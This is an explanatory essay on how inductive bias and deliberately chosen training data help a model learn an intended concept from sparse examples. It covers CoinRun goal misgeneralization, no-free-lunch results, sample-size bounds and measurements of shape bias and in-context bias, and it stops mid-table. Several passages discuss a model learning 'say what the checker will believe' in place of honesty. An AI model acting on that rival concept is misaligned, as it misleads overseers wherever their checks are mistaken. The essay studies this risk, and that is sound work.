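# Teaching a model the intended concept from too few examples: what inductive bias and training-data bias can do

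## The problem: a few examples fit many concepts

Developers train a machine-learning model on example cases labelled with the answers they want. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. Developers then use the model on new cases. If the training examples fit more than one rule, the model can learn a rule that gives the right answer for every training example but wrong answers for new cases. The two broad ways to steer training towards the right rule are to build a preference for it into the learner and to choose training data that favours it.

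### One coin and two rules

In the simple video game CoinRun, a figure starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that picks a move at each step) on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent received a reward of 10 for getting the coin and nothing for anything else. Both "get the coin" and "go right" earn the full reward on every such level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

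A concept is a rule that sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not. In the game, the cases are the ways a level can end, and the concept determines which endings count as success. Getting the coin is the intended concept, the one the makers want the model to learn, whether or not they can define it. Going right is a rival concept because it fits the same training examples but sorts some other cases differently. "Go to the tall wall" also fits the training levels, as Langosco and colleagues point out, and so does "go right unless the sky is green" if no training level had a green sky.

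A level with the coin at the far right is an ambiguous example, because the intended concept and its rival lead to the same answer. A level with the coin on a ledge halfway along is a disambiguating example, because the two answers differ. The agent's training data contained no disambiguating examples, so it was sparse, meaning that it had too few examples, or too narrow a range of them, to rule out the rival concepts. Sparse data can still be very large. A program generates CoinRun's levels with endless variation in their layout, but Langosco and colleagues found that this variety did not stop the agent from learning the rival concept, because the coin's position did not vary.

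A case is out-of-distribution when it is of a kind that the training data does not cover. For this agent, every level with the coin somewhere other than the far right is out-of-distribution. A level with unfamiliar scenery and the coin at the far right is also out-of-distribution, but it is still ambiguous, so a good score on it is no evidence of which concept the agent learned. Developers who test a model on new material can therefore miss the problem.

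### Why no learner can do without a preference

In a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a neutral learner, one that follows the data and adds nothing of its own, would be useless. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) sets out his reasoning. Mitchell called the set of all generalizations that agree with the training examples the version space. The examples give no basis for choosing among these generalizations, since all of them fit. A learner that only stores the examples avoids the choice but has no answer for any new case. To handle new cases, it needs some other basis for choosing, which Mitchell called bias. The useful kinds he listed include factual knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the training data came from, a preference for simplicity, and analogy with things learned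 before.

The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this point. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into tasty and not tasty. After someone has tried six kinds, four of these 256 concepts still fit, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds. Whatever a learner guesses about those two, it gets both right under one of the four concepts, one right under two of them, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four, every learner gets half its guesses right, the same as random guessing.

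The count works for any finite problem. If there are *n* possible cases and *k* possible answers, and the learner has seen *m* cases, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules still fit. For any unseen case, an equal number of those rules give each of the *k* answers. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) concluded that for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, as many problems on which the first does better on unseen cases as problems on which the second does. This holds even when the first method picks whichever algorithm did best on held-back data and the second picks whichever did worst.

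The same result can be stated in terms of priors, the weights a learner gives each concept before it sees any examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that a learner which starts with equal weight on every possible rule ends with probability 1/*k* on each of the *k* possible answers to an unseen case, the same as before it saw any examples. Examples rule out the concepts that don't fit them, but they don't change the relative weights of the concepts that remain. Ten thousand levels with the coin at the far right fit both "get the coin" and "go right", so the ratio between the weights of these two concepts stays the same as in the prior.

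How much should this worry anyone? The averages run over all conceivable problems, most of which are patternless, and critics have fastened on that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that to treat all problems as equally likely is already to assume that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add evidence about the problems people actually have. Real datasets compress well, which random ones do not, and neural networks lean towards simple patterns too; even language models with random, untrained weights favour simple sequences. A single flexible learner with a taste for simplicity can thus do well on many real tasks. What survives the criticism is the modest lesson that Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept themselves, namely that any procedure working from data alone must have some inductive bias, meaning whatever makes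 a learner prefer one concept over another when both fit the training data. ("Prefer" implies no wish on the learner's part, only that training tends to end at one concept and not the other.)

The bias towards simplicity that makes learning possible may also lead the coin agent to the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a rival goal precisely when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for instance because it rests on simpler features, and "go right" looks easier to learn than "find the coin". Waters and Honenberger make a related point about bias in general. When each case has only two possible answers, one of the rules that fit the training examples is wrong about every new case, and a learner biased towards that rule does worse than one that refuses to answer.

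Simplicity is also hard to define objectively. Ebtekar and colleagues ask for a rule on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, given that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would leave every number unchanged, which sends 0 to 0. But the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits the three examples and sends 0 to 9. Calling the first rule simpler expresses a bias that the examples did not supply. Past experience can't supply that bias from nothing either, because learning which biases worked on earlier problems is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to it, so some preference has to come from outside the data.

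### Two places to put the preference

One source of preference among concepts is the learner itself. Its makers choose an architecture (the layout of the computation), a training method and a set of starting weights, and each choice favours some concepts over others. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues' *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives two elementary examples. Linear regression assumes that the answer changes in proportion to the inputs, and the nearest-neighbour method assumes that a new case resembles the training cases closest to it. An inductive bias can be a hard limit, as in linear regression, which rules out every relationship but a straight line. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recommends a soft bias instead, where the learner can represent any solution but favours some of them. A soft bias is safer for a concept like honesty, because a misplaced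 hard limit permanently excludes the intended concept.

The effect of a bias is greatest far from the data. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of someone who logs how energetic they feel for a couple of days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines to predict the rest of the month. The prediction is decent between the points, but beyond them it keeps falling, while real energy goes up and down. However many points are added, this problem remains, because the method still extends a straight line past the last one.

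The other place is the training data. Data bias here means deliberately choosing data that favours the intended concept. The makers of the coin agent could have varied the coin's position on some levels, and they would have had to decide how many. For a language model, the choice also includes the context of each example, such as an instruction or an explanation beside it, and the training that comes earlier. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned a model to sort sentences into two classes, using training data that fitted a grammatical rule and a crude one ("the" comes before "a") equally well. The researchers then replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the data with sentences on which the crude rule fails. This simplest form of data bias requires the makers to find disambiguating cases and know the right answers to them.

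In everyday use, "data bias" is a criticism of a dataset that misrepresents the world or some group of people, as when a model learns shoppers' tastes from records that give a false picture of what women buy. Waters and Honenberger divide such faults into errors of representation and unequal treatment. They also count inductive bias as unequal treatment, but of possible generalizations rather than people, and no learner can predict anything new without some of it. They mention one deliberate skew that most people would welcome, which is oversampling an under-represented group. The data bias that matters here is of this last kind. A training set with many coins in odd places may teach a model the intended concept better than a representative sample would, even if it poorly reflects the levels that players will meet.

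### Where the two remedies meet

The line between learner and data is blurred because developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict general text. Midtraining continues with documents that are usually more specialized, mixed with some of the general text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of examples of the wanted behaviour. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) bases its analysis on the fact that midtraining affects later training only through these starting weights. So when fine-tuning begins, all the earlier data has become part of the learner's prior.

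Some researchers deliberately choose training data to give a model an inductive bias. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) describes models the size of GPT-2, an early language model, that were each trained on an artificial language built around a single structural principle before seeing any human language. The researchers then fine-tuned them on limited amounts of English, Japanese and Basque to compare how well each structure prepared a model for real languages.

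*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives exactly how pretraining affects fine-tuning in a very simple network, where each input feature has its own few weights. Many solutions fit the fine-tuning examples, and training ends at the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for relying on a feature is smaller if pretraining relied on it heavily. This effect depends on the size of the weights before pretraining and on how developers reset part of the network afterwards, and under some of these settings the pretraining task has no influence on the outcome. Experiments with larger networks, on images and on arithmetic, confirmed that the initial weights affect how fine-tuning generalizes, but they do not establish that the formula holds for a large language model.

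*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) treats inductive bias as partly external to the learner, because the concepts a learner can readily reach also depend on the data it meets. That seems right, but inductive bias and data bias are still two different things a developer can change, even if changing the data now also changes the learner later. For example, an agent that spent its early training chasing coins all over the screen would already have a prior favouring the coin when it reached levels where the coin is at the far right.

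### Concepts that nobody can write down

The coin game is easy in one respect because its makers can define success in a line of code and so produce as many disambiguating levels as they like. Honesty has no such definition. People easily recognise clear cases of honesty and dishonesty, such as a car seller who points out a known fault and one who hides it. But when they try to define honesty, their definition fails on the next example. They also disagree about edge cases, such as a polite compliment, a true statement chosen to mislead, or a confident answer that was really a guess.

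Without a definition, developers cannot generate correct answers with a program and have to collect them from people, case by case. People also disagree about edge cases, so some have no agreed answer to collect. This disagreement is a milder problem, because several slightly different concepts of honesty share the central cases, and most developers would be content with a model that learned any of them. The dangerous alternatives also fit the central cases, but no one would call them honesty. One is "say what the person checking the answer will believe." It matches honesty wherever the checker knows the truth, which covers nearly every example a checker can label with confidence, and differs from honesty where the checker is mistaken. Examples that distinguish the two concepts are therefore scarce, and a bigger budget for labels does not remove the cause.

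A developer with too few examples to single out the intended concept has to rely on inductive bias or training-data bias, perhaps without being able to say concretely what that bias is. Some critics regard this inability as disqualifying. Can a preference in the learner, or in the data that shaped it, replace the missing examples?

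## Estimating how much bias a concept needs

A preference for the intended concept must be strong enough to outweigh the rival concepts that also fit the training data. If there are only a few rivals, a slight preference may be enough. Some pessimists argue from a simple count that there are far too many rivals for any realistic training set to rule out.

### The counting argument

Each possible yes/no concept corresponds to a set of cases, so *n* cases give 2ⁿ possible concepts, or 256 for the eight kinds of oatmeal. The online essay *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* contrasts the space of possible things, which is already much larger than reality, with the space of concepts, which is far larger still.

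Suppose that 20 yes/no features describe any statement a person might make: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, whether it leaves out something the listener needs, and so on. The features combine into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different cases. A concept assigns yes or no to every case, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible concepts, a number with more than 315,000 digits. Each new label rules out exactly half of the concepts that are still possible. Identifying a single concept therefore takes 1,048,576 labels, one for every case, which leaves no cases to predict.

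With ordinary amounts of data, a model can learn only a small fraction of the possible concepts. The labels on 10,000 cases can form 2 to the power of 10,000 different patterns, so a model that settles on one concept for each pattern can learn at most that many concepts. Its inductive bias determines which ones. People who make this argument often call these concepts "natural".

The pessimists then argue that "avoid deception" is probably not one of the natural concepts, because nobody can define deception precisely and what counts as deception depends heavily on context. This second step is much weaker than the first. The count shows that most concepts are unreachable but not which ones, and the lack of a definition is only weak evidence that this is one of them.

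### The reply from poetry

One objection to the count is that it would rule out all machine learning. Photographs and emails can also be sorted in that many ways, yet models learn to recognise cats and spam from ordinary amounts of data. Poetry is a closer comparison to honesty, because neither has an agreed definition. Language models could write recognisable poems before they could do arithmetic reliably, although arithmetic is much easier to define. Either training can reach far fewer concepts than the count assumes, or it rules them out far faster. Word learning supports the same conclusion, because a child can pick up a word's meaning from a modest number of uses. That would be impossible if every set of cases were a serious candidate for the meaning.

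The blog post *counting arguments and ai* likens such counts to creationist calculations of the odds that all the parts of an organism came together at once. Those calculations leave out the intermediate steps and the fact that most things that work are similar to other things that work. The comparison is fair as far as the number of concepts goes, since training doesn't draw a concept at random from all possible sets of cases. It changes the model's weights in small steps and keeps most of what already worked. But a concept similar to honesty may also work on every training example, and small steps can lead to it just as easily.

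Defenders of the counting argument answer that nobody trained a model on poetry as a separate concept. Models learned it from a much broader task, predicting the next word of general text, for which the text itself supplies the right answers. To teach honesty the same way, developers would need a broader task that a model can do well only by being honest, and such a task may be as hard to specify as honesty. Predicting text is not such a task, because people's writing contains lies and a good predictor reproduces them wherever they are likely. Mistakes on borderline cases also matter more for honesty than for poetry, since nobody is harmed if two models disagree about whether a piece of unmetered prose is a poem.

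Training on general text can explain how a language model learned about poetry, but this explanation also applies to deception, so it largely undermines the argument from the number of possible concepts. General text is full of accusations, confessions and stories about liars, so the model learns about deception too and can produce convincing examples of it on request. It is still unclear whether a small set of fine-tuning examples will tie the model's behaviour to honesty or to a rival concept it also learned, such as "say what the person checking the answer will believe". That depends on how much weight the learner gives to each of these two concepts, not on how many concepts are possible.

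### From a count to a number of examples

Learning theory has a standard bound that turns the size of the competition into a number of training examples:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

*H* is the set of concepts that the learner can end up with, which must include the intended one, and |*H*| is the number of concepts in it. The *m* training examples come independently and at random from some source of cases. ε (epsilon) is the largest share of new cases from the same source that the makers will let the model get wrong, and δ (delta) is the risk they accept of drawing an unlucky training set in which a worse concept fits every example. The natural logarithm, ln, grows by about 0.69 whenever the number inside it doubles. If *m* is at least this large, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in *H* that fits all the training examples is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases.

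The proof starts with a concept that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. Such a concept fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all *m* examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| such concepts, so the chance that any of them fits all *m* examples is below |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for *m* gives the bound.

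With the same 20 features, and with ε and δ both set to 0.05, 1/ε is 20 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. If *H* contains every possible concept, ln|*H*| is 1,048,576 × 0.693, or about 727,000, and the bound is about 14.5 million examples. That is nearly 14 times the number of different inputs. The bound can exceed the number of inputs because it gives a number of examples that is always sufficient, which can be much larger than the number a learner needs.

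A direct calculation gives a lower figure for a concept picked at random from all the possible ones. The learner can only guess on inputs it hasn't seen and gets half of them wrong, so it has to see about 90 percent of all inputs to bring its error rate down to 5 percent. That takes about 2.4 million random draws if every input is equally likely and repeats are allowed. This is a sixth of the bound, but it still means that a learner with no preference among concepts has to memorise nearly everything.

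Suppose *H* is restricted to conjunctions, such as "the speaker believes the statement and it leaves out nothing the listener needs". A conjunction can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so 20 features give 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of this number is about 22, equivalent to about 32 bits (a bit is one halving of the possibilities), and the bound falls to about 500 examples. This hard limit helps only if the intended concept is a conjunction of these features.

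The bound also has a form for a soft bias, which gives every concept some weight. Let *P*(*h*) be the prior weight of a concept *h*, with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. The bound becomes:

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))

The only change to the proof is that it divides the accepted risk δ among the concepts in proportion to their weights rather than equally. If all the weights are equal, *P*(*h*) is 1/|*H*| and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The bound applies to whichever concept the learner ends up with. If the learner always picks the heaviest concept that fits the examples, its choice is at least as heavy as the intended concept, which also fits. The prior weight of the intended concept is therefore enough to work out how many examples suffice.

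For a concept with a prior weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one part in a quadrillion, the answer is about 750 examples. At this level of ε, each further halving of the weight adds only about 14 more. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on a bias they can't describe, because the intended concept can start with a minute weight and still be learned from a moderate number of examples, provided that the examples are evidence against the competing concepts.

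Description length helps to interpret these weights. One common kind of prior gives a weight of 2⁻ᵇ to a concept whose shortest description takes *b* bits in some fixed language. A definition 600 characters long, at 8 bits per character, takes 4,800 bits, which corresponds to about 67,000 examples, a large but feasible labelling project. The hard part is that the language, and therefore the learner's prior, must already contain the meanings of the words in the definition. If the makers will tolerate only one error in 1,000 cases instead of one in 20, all these example counts grow fiftyfold, and the 750 examples become about 38,000.

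Neural networks have no explicit list of prior weights, and training isn't guaranteed to find the concept with the highest prior weight among those that fit the examples. The bound therefore shows how much a known bias reduces the number of examples needed, but we can't use it to calculate how many a particular language model needs.

### Where the guarantee stops

The bound covers only new cases that come from the same source as the training cases. If every training statement is about a subject on which the checker knows the truth, the features "the statement is true" and "the checker believes the statement" have the same value in every example. Two conjunctions that differ only in which of these features they use then give the same answers on all the training data. The proof assumes that each example has some chance of ruling out a bad concept, but none of these examples can rule out the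 conjunction that uses the checker's belief, whether there are 500 of them or 14.5 million.

The guarantee still holds here, because it covers only errors on cases from that source, and neither concept makes any. It doesn't cover statements the checker gets wrong.

Another problem is that a rival concept can differ from honesty on 1 percent of the training source and still meet a standard that allows 5 percent error. That 1 percent may contain the cases developers care about most.

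As with the coin agent, such examples leave the ratio of the two prior weights unchanged. If the rival starts with 1,000 times the weight of honesty, something else has to supply about 10 bits in favour of honesty, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A single correctly labelled example on which the two disagree would rule the rival out altogether. So even when the bias a concept needs is small in bits, more data of the same kind may be unable to supply it.

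### Measuring the missing bias

The sample-size bound takes the bias as given and yields a number of examples. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, worked in the opposite direction. They took the training data as given and asked how much bias was still missing. They started from a very broad space of functions, meaning rules that turn inputs into answers, and considered only the functions that fit the training data. Their measure is the negative logarithm of the share of these functions that also do well on the test data:

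missing bias = −log₂ *P*(low test error, given a perfect fit to the training data)

If one function in eight does well, the learner lacks 3 bits. In the oatmeal example, four concepts still fit after six bowls and only one of them is right about both untried bowls, so the taster lacks 2 bits. If the taster can tolerate one mistake on those two bowls, three of the four concepts are acceptable, and the taster lacks only about 0.4 bits.

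Nobody can list all the functions that sort photographs, so Boopathy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the bias needed. They proved, under some assumptions about smoothness, that a function which fits the training data will also do well on the test data if it is close enough to the true function. How close it has to be depends on how far the test cases lie from the training cases. To simplify the data, they placed each class of images on its own sphere, with as many dimensions as the images really vary in. They built the functions out of waves on these spheres and limited how rapidly the waves could change. Each wave has a strength the learner must get right, and each training example fixes a few of these strengths. The missing bias is roughly the number of strengths left free, multiplied by the precision each one needs.

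The estimated amount of bias grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary, but only logarithmically as the allowed error rate falls. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, requires about 10⁴¹ bits. Omniglot, in which a model has to recognise handwritten characters after seeing one example of each, requires about 10¹⁴⁵. Omniglot needs more bias, even though its characters look simpler than photographs, because each input is a whole set of images and the answer is a way of classifying further images, so there are many more dimensions to generalise over.

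These numbers can't be a practical estimate of what a developer has to supply. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and much smaller networks classify ImageNet well. Boopathy and colleagues attribute the size of the figures to the size of the space they started from, and did not intend the measure to be quantitatively precise. That starting point also partly explains why many times more training data hardly reduces the figure for ImageNet, because an example in a space with so little structure gives information only about inputs close to it.

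They also estimated how much bias different architectures contribute, by using each model's test error as the target error in the formula. On ImageNet, the estimates were 2.06 × 10⁴¹ bits for a linear classifier, 2.36 × 10⁴¹ for the convolutional network ResNet-50, and 2.46 × 10⁴¹ for the large vision transformer ViT-H/14. The vision transformer contributes only 19 percent more than the linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gap between the same two models is 56 percent. The size of the space dominates both totals. The ranking is more informative, because the transformer comes out ahead of the convolutional networks even though its architecture arguably restricts it less. The measure depends on how well a bias suits the task, so a stricter bias doesn't automatically count for more.

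### A direct estimate, and how far to trust it

Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the upper limit with an estimate from samples. They also made the starting point explicit by choosing a distribution of functions and defining the missing bias as the negative logarithm of the probability that a function drawn from it reaches the target error on the test data. Starting from a distribution better suited to the task leaves fewer bits of missing bias.

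They compared two starting points, both of which take the training data into account. One was a very flexible family of smooth functions called a Gaussian kernel space, from which they drew 100,000 functions for each task. The other was a fully connected neural network with nine layers of 512 units, which they trained 100 times with different random starting weights and example orders. Functions that reach the target error can be too rare to appear in such samples, so the researchers fitted a form of the chi-squared distribution with three adjustable numbers to the sampled functions' errors and used its tail to estimate how rare such functions are.

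| Task | Upper limit, 2023 method (bits) | Estimate from kernel space, 2024 (bits) | Estimate from neural networks, 2024 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 4.41 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.48 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3.43 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters, one example each) | 1.79 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

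The columns are not exactly comparable, because the pendulum task changed somewhat between the two papers and the Omniglot task went from a choice among 20 characters in 2023 to a choice among five in 2024. Still, these changes can hardly explain the drop from 10³² to a few hundred bits. Most of the drop comes from replacing a loose limit with an estimate and from starting in a narrower space.

The last two columns differ by about 2,500 bits for MNIST and 2,300 for CIFAR-10. Boopathy and colleagues concluded that choosing to use a neural network at all supplies much more bias than choosing a particular architecture. The difference for Omniglot is only about 930 bits. They attribute this to a plain network having no built-in assumption that a new image should relate to its label in the way the example images relate to theirs. Specialised methods for learning from few examples do build in this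 assumption, and five of them supplied between 1,400 and 2,500 bits.

The architecture figures for other tasks vary widely. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, a fully connected network contributed nothing beyond the starting point, the early convolutional network AlexNet contributed 67.5 bits, and DenseNet, a later design with many connections between its layers, contributed 507.1 bits. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, most architectures scored zero, and the highest scores were 7.7 and 7.2 bits respectively. A score of zero means a random network from the starting distribution does better than the architecture.

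Some of those zeros are hard to believe. AlexNet scores zero on CIFAR-10, the same as a linear classifier, although in the 2023 figures it contributed 20 percent more than the linear classifier on the same images. The cause may be the way Boopathy and colleagues converted earlier results. The method requires the average squared distance between a model's outputs and the correct ones, but earlier publications report accuracy, so they used 1 minus the accuracy instead. The two quantities can differ a lot.

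The curve is a more serious weakness. 100 sampled networks are enough to measure probabilities directly only down to about one in 100, which is less than 7 bits. The estimate of 37.6 bits for MNIST implies that about one trained network in 200 billion would reach the target, and the estimate for Omniglot implies one in 10⁵⁸⁰. Both estimates depend on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the sampled range. The researchers derived a limit on their method's error, but it includes a term for how badly the curve fits, and that term vanishes only if the real errors follow the assumed distribution. Their mathematical argument for this distribution applies to the kernel functions, not to trained networks. The kernel figures are also flawed because the researchers stopped that calculation before it had fully converged, so the sampled functions may not fit the training data exactly.

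Honesty poses a further problem because both methods need a target error on test cases whose right answers someone knows. The benchmark figures for images also assume that the test cases resemble the training cases. The definition allows the two to differ, so unlike the sample-size bound, it can express how much bias a model needs on out-of-distribution cases. But if honesty and its rivals agree on the test set, the rivals would count as successes and the missing bias would look smaller than it is.

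On a small scale, developers can apply the definition without a curve. They can train the same model many times from different random starting weights, test each copy on disambiguating examples, and count how many learned the intended concept. If one in eight did, about 3 bits are missing. If none of 100 did, probably more than 5 bits are missing, but developers can't tell from the count how much more.

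## Measuring which concept a model already prefers

Developers who know which concept a model already prefers can tell whether they need to add a bias, and later whether the bias they added worked. They can infer the preference from the model's answers to cases where the concepts imply different answers, but they can't determine it by inspecting the weights.

### The test

The basic procedure has five steps:

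1. List the intended concept and the rivals that fit the same examples.
2. Train the model on ambiguous examples only.
3. Test it on disambiguating examples and record which concept each answer matches.
4. Repeat with other random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the examples.
5. Repeat the whole test after every change to the learner or the data.

The training set has to leave out examples that fit only one of the two concepts. Such examples are evidence for that concept, so the result would reflect them as well as the model's own preference. If the concepts disagree on every test case and each case has only two possible answers, every answer matches exactly one concept. The percentages of answers matching each concept then add up to 100, and 50 percent for each means the model has no overall preference. A model that guesses also scores about 50 percent,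 so testers should check that it can learn each concept separately.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, recount that models that differ only in their seed can be equally accurate on familiar data but vary widely on out-of-distribution data. An average over seeds can hide this variation. If ten copies of the coin agent, trained with different seeds, go for the coin on an average of 70 percent of the test levels, every copy may be inconsistent, or seven may have learned "get the coin" and three "go right".

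Developers still need the test because a model does not always prefer the simpler concept. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) showed this in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*. They divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and added to each photograph an extra layer of pixels whose simple pattern also revealed the group. A plain fully connected network always used the pattern. Two convolutional networks used it only when it lay in a direction to which their architecture is sensitive. Otherwise they relied on the photographs alone, although that rule is more complicated and gave worse test accuracy. Asking a language model which concept it follows can't replace the test, because its description of its motives may not match its behavior.

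### Texture and shape

A photograph of an elephant shows both the elephant's outline and its skin. Most photographs are like this, so they fit both "name the object by its shape" and "name the object by its texture". *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports how well a network can label ImageNet photographs from texture alone. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0 percent of the photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

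To get disambiguating images, they used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, and produced such things as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these images in 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks. All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" was able to recognise the cat in its normal fur. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes out the usual score:

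shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

People scored 95.9 percent, ResNet-50 22.1 percent, and the other three networks between 17.2 and 42.9 percent. The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. On the same test, its shape bias was 81 percent. Since the architecture was the same, the original preference for texture must have depended heavily on the training data. The new network was less accurate on ordinary photographs than the original, at 60.2 percent compared with 76.1, but a version trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on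 ordinary ones reached 76.7 percent.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the repainted images carry over colour and bits of outline along with the texture, which may push networks towards "texture" answers. The human participants chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have pushed them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that keeps the conflicting texture only inside the object. This change increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had increased that of other networks. A score of 22 percent therefore depends on the test images as well as the network.

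Newer image models still differ in whether they prefer shape or texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders mostly followed texture when the two conflicted, while encoders also guided by language during training shifted markedly towards shape. For models that take both images and text, the measured preference depends partly on the prompt. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), neutral prompts often gave results similar to prompts that asked for shape, while prompts that asked for texture changed the answers more.

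### Prompts that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) applied the test to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In one prompt, every review labeled 1 was a positive film review and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the labels could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows which rule it is following.

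Each prompt held 16 ambiguous examples, eight per label. For every pair of rules, the researchers drew three random sets of examples and tested two versions of GPT-3, a base model and one trained further to follow instructions, on 1,200 cases where the two rules gave different labels. On reviews, both models strongly preferred to label by the reviewer's opinion rather than by features such as the review's length or final punctuation mark. On sentence-pair tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, the base model tended to prefer shallow rules like "the two sentences share their words", while the instruction-trained model preferred the standard task. Neither had a clear preference on comments that might be toxic.

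Si and colleagues then changed the prompts to favour one rule. The table gives the average agreement with that rule before the change, in percent, and how much agreement rose or fell afterwards, in percentage points. The columns for the standard task leave out the reviews, where both models already preferred that task.

| Change to the prompt | Standard task, base model | Standard task, instruction-trained | Rival rule, base model | Rival rule, instruction-trained |
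|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agreement) | 39.5 | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Label words that name the feature | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| An instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| An explanation after each example | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples for half the prompt | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The last row is the most surprising. In the sample-size bound, one example that contradicts a rule is enough to rule it out. Here eight of the 16 examples contradicted the standard task, yet the instruction-trained model followed the rival rule on only 51.6 percent of test cases. A template explanation beside each ambiguous example worked better, bringing agreement with the rival rule to 64.3 percent. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar task, in which case evidence for an unfamiliar rule would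 have less effect than it should.

The averages also hide large differences between rules. When the instruction-trained model had to sort sentence pairs by whether they came from government documents or fiction, meaningful label words raised its agreement from 28.7 to 95.5 percent. The same technique lowered agreement by 4.5 points when the rule was about sentence length. For the base model, explanations meant to favour the word-overlap rule reduced agreement with it by 19.5 points. A developer who added those explanations and did not retest would have made things worse without noticing. Both models are old, so we can infer little about current models from their preferences, but the experiment is easy to repeat because it needs no training run.

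### Many small datasets instead of one rival

Sometimes the intended concept is not a single rule but a way of understanding a whole domain, from which many rules could follow. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed an "inductive bias probe" for this situation. The tester begins with a world model, which assigns every input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, the inputs are sequences of moves, and two sequences that lead to the same board are in the same state. The tester then generates many small datasets by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, fits the pretrained model to each dataset separately, and looks at its predictions for inputs that were not in the dataset. There is no single right answer for these inputs, so the probe doesn't measure accuracy. It checks whether the predictions follow the boundaries between states:

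R-IB = *P*(same prediction, given the same state)

D-IB = 1 − *P*(same prediction, given different states)

R-IB measures the bias towards respecting states and D-IB the bias towards distinguishing them. Suppose the inputs *a* and *b* are in one state, *c* and *d* are in another, and the model has been through three fits:

| Predictions for *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree |
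|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
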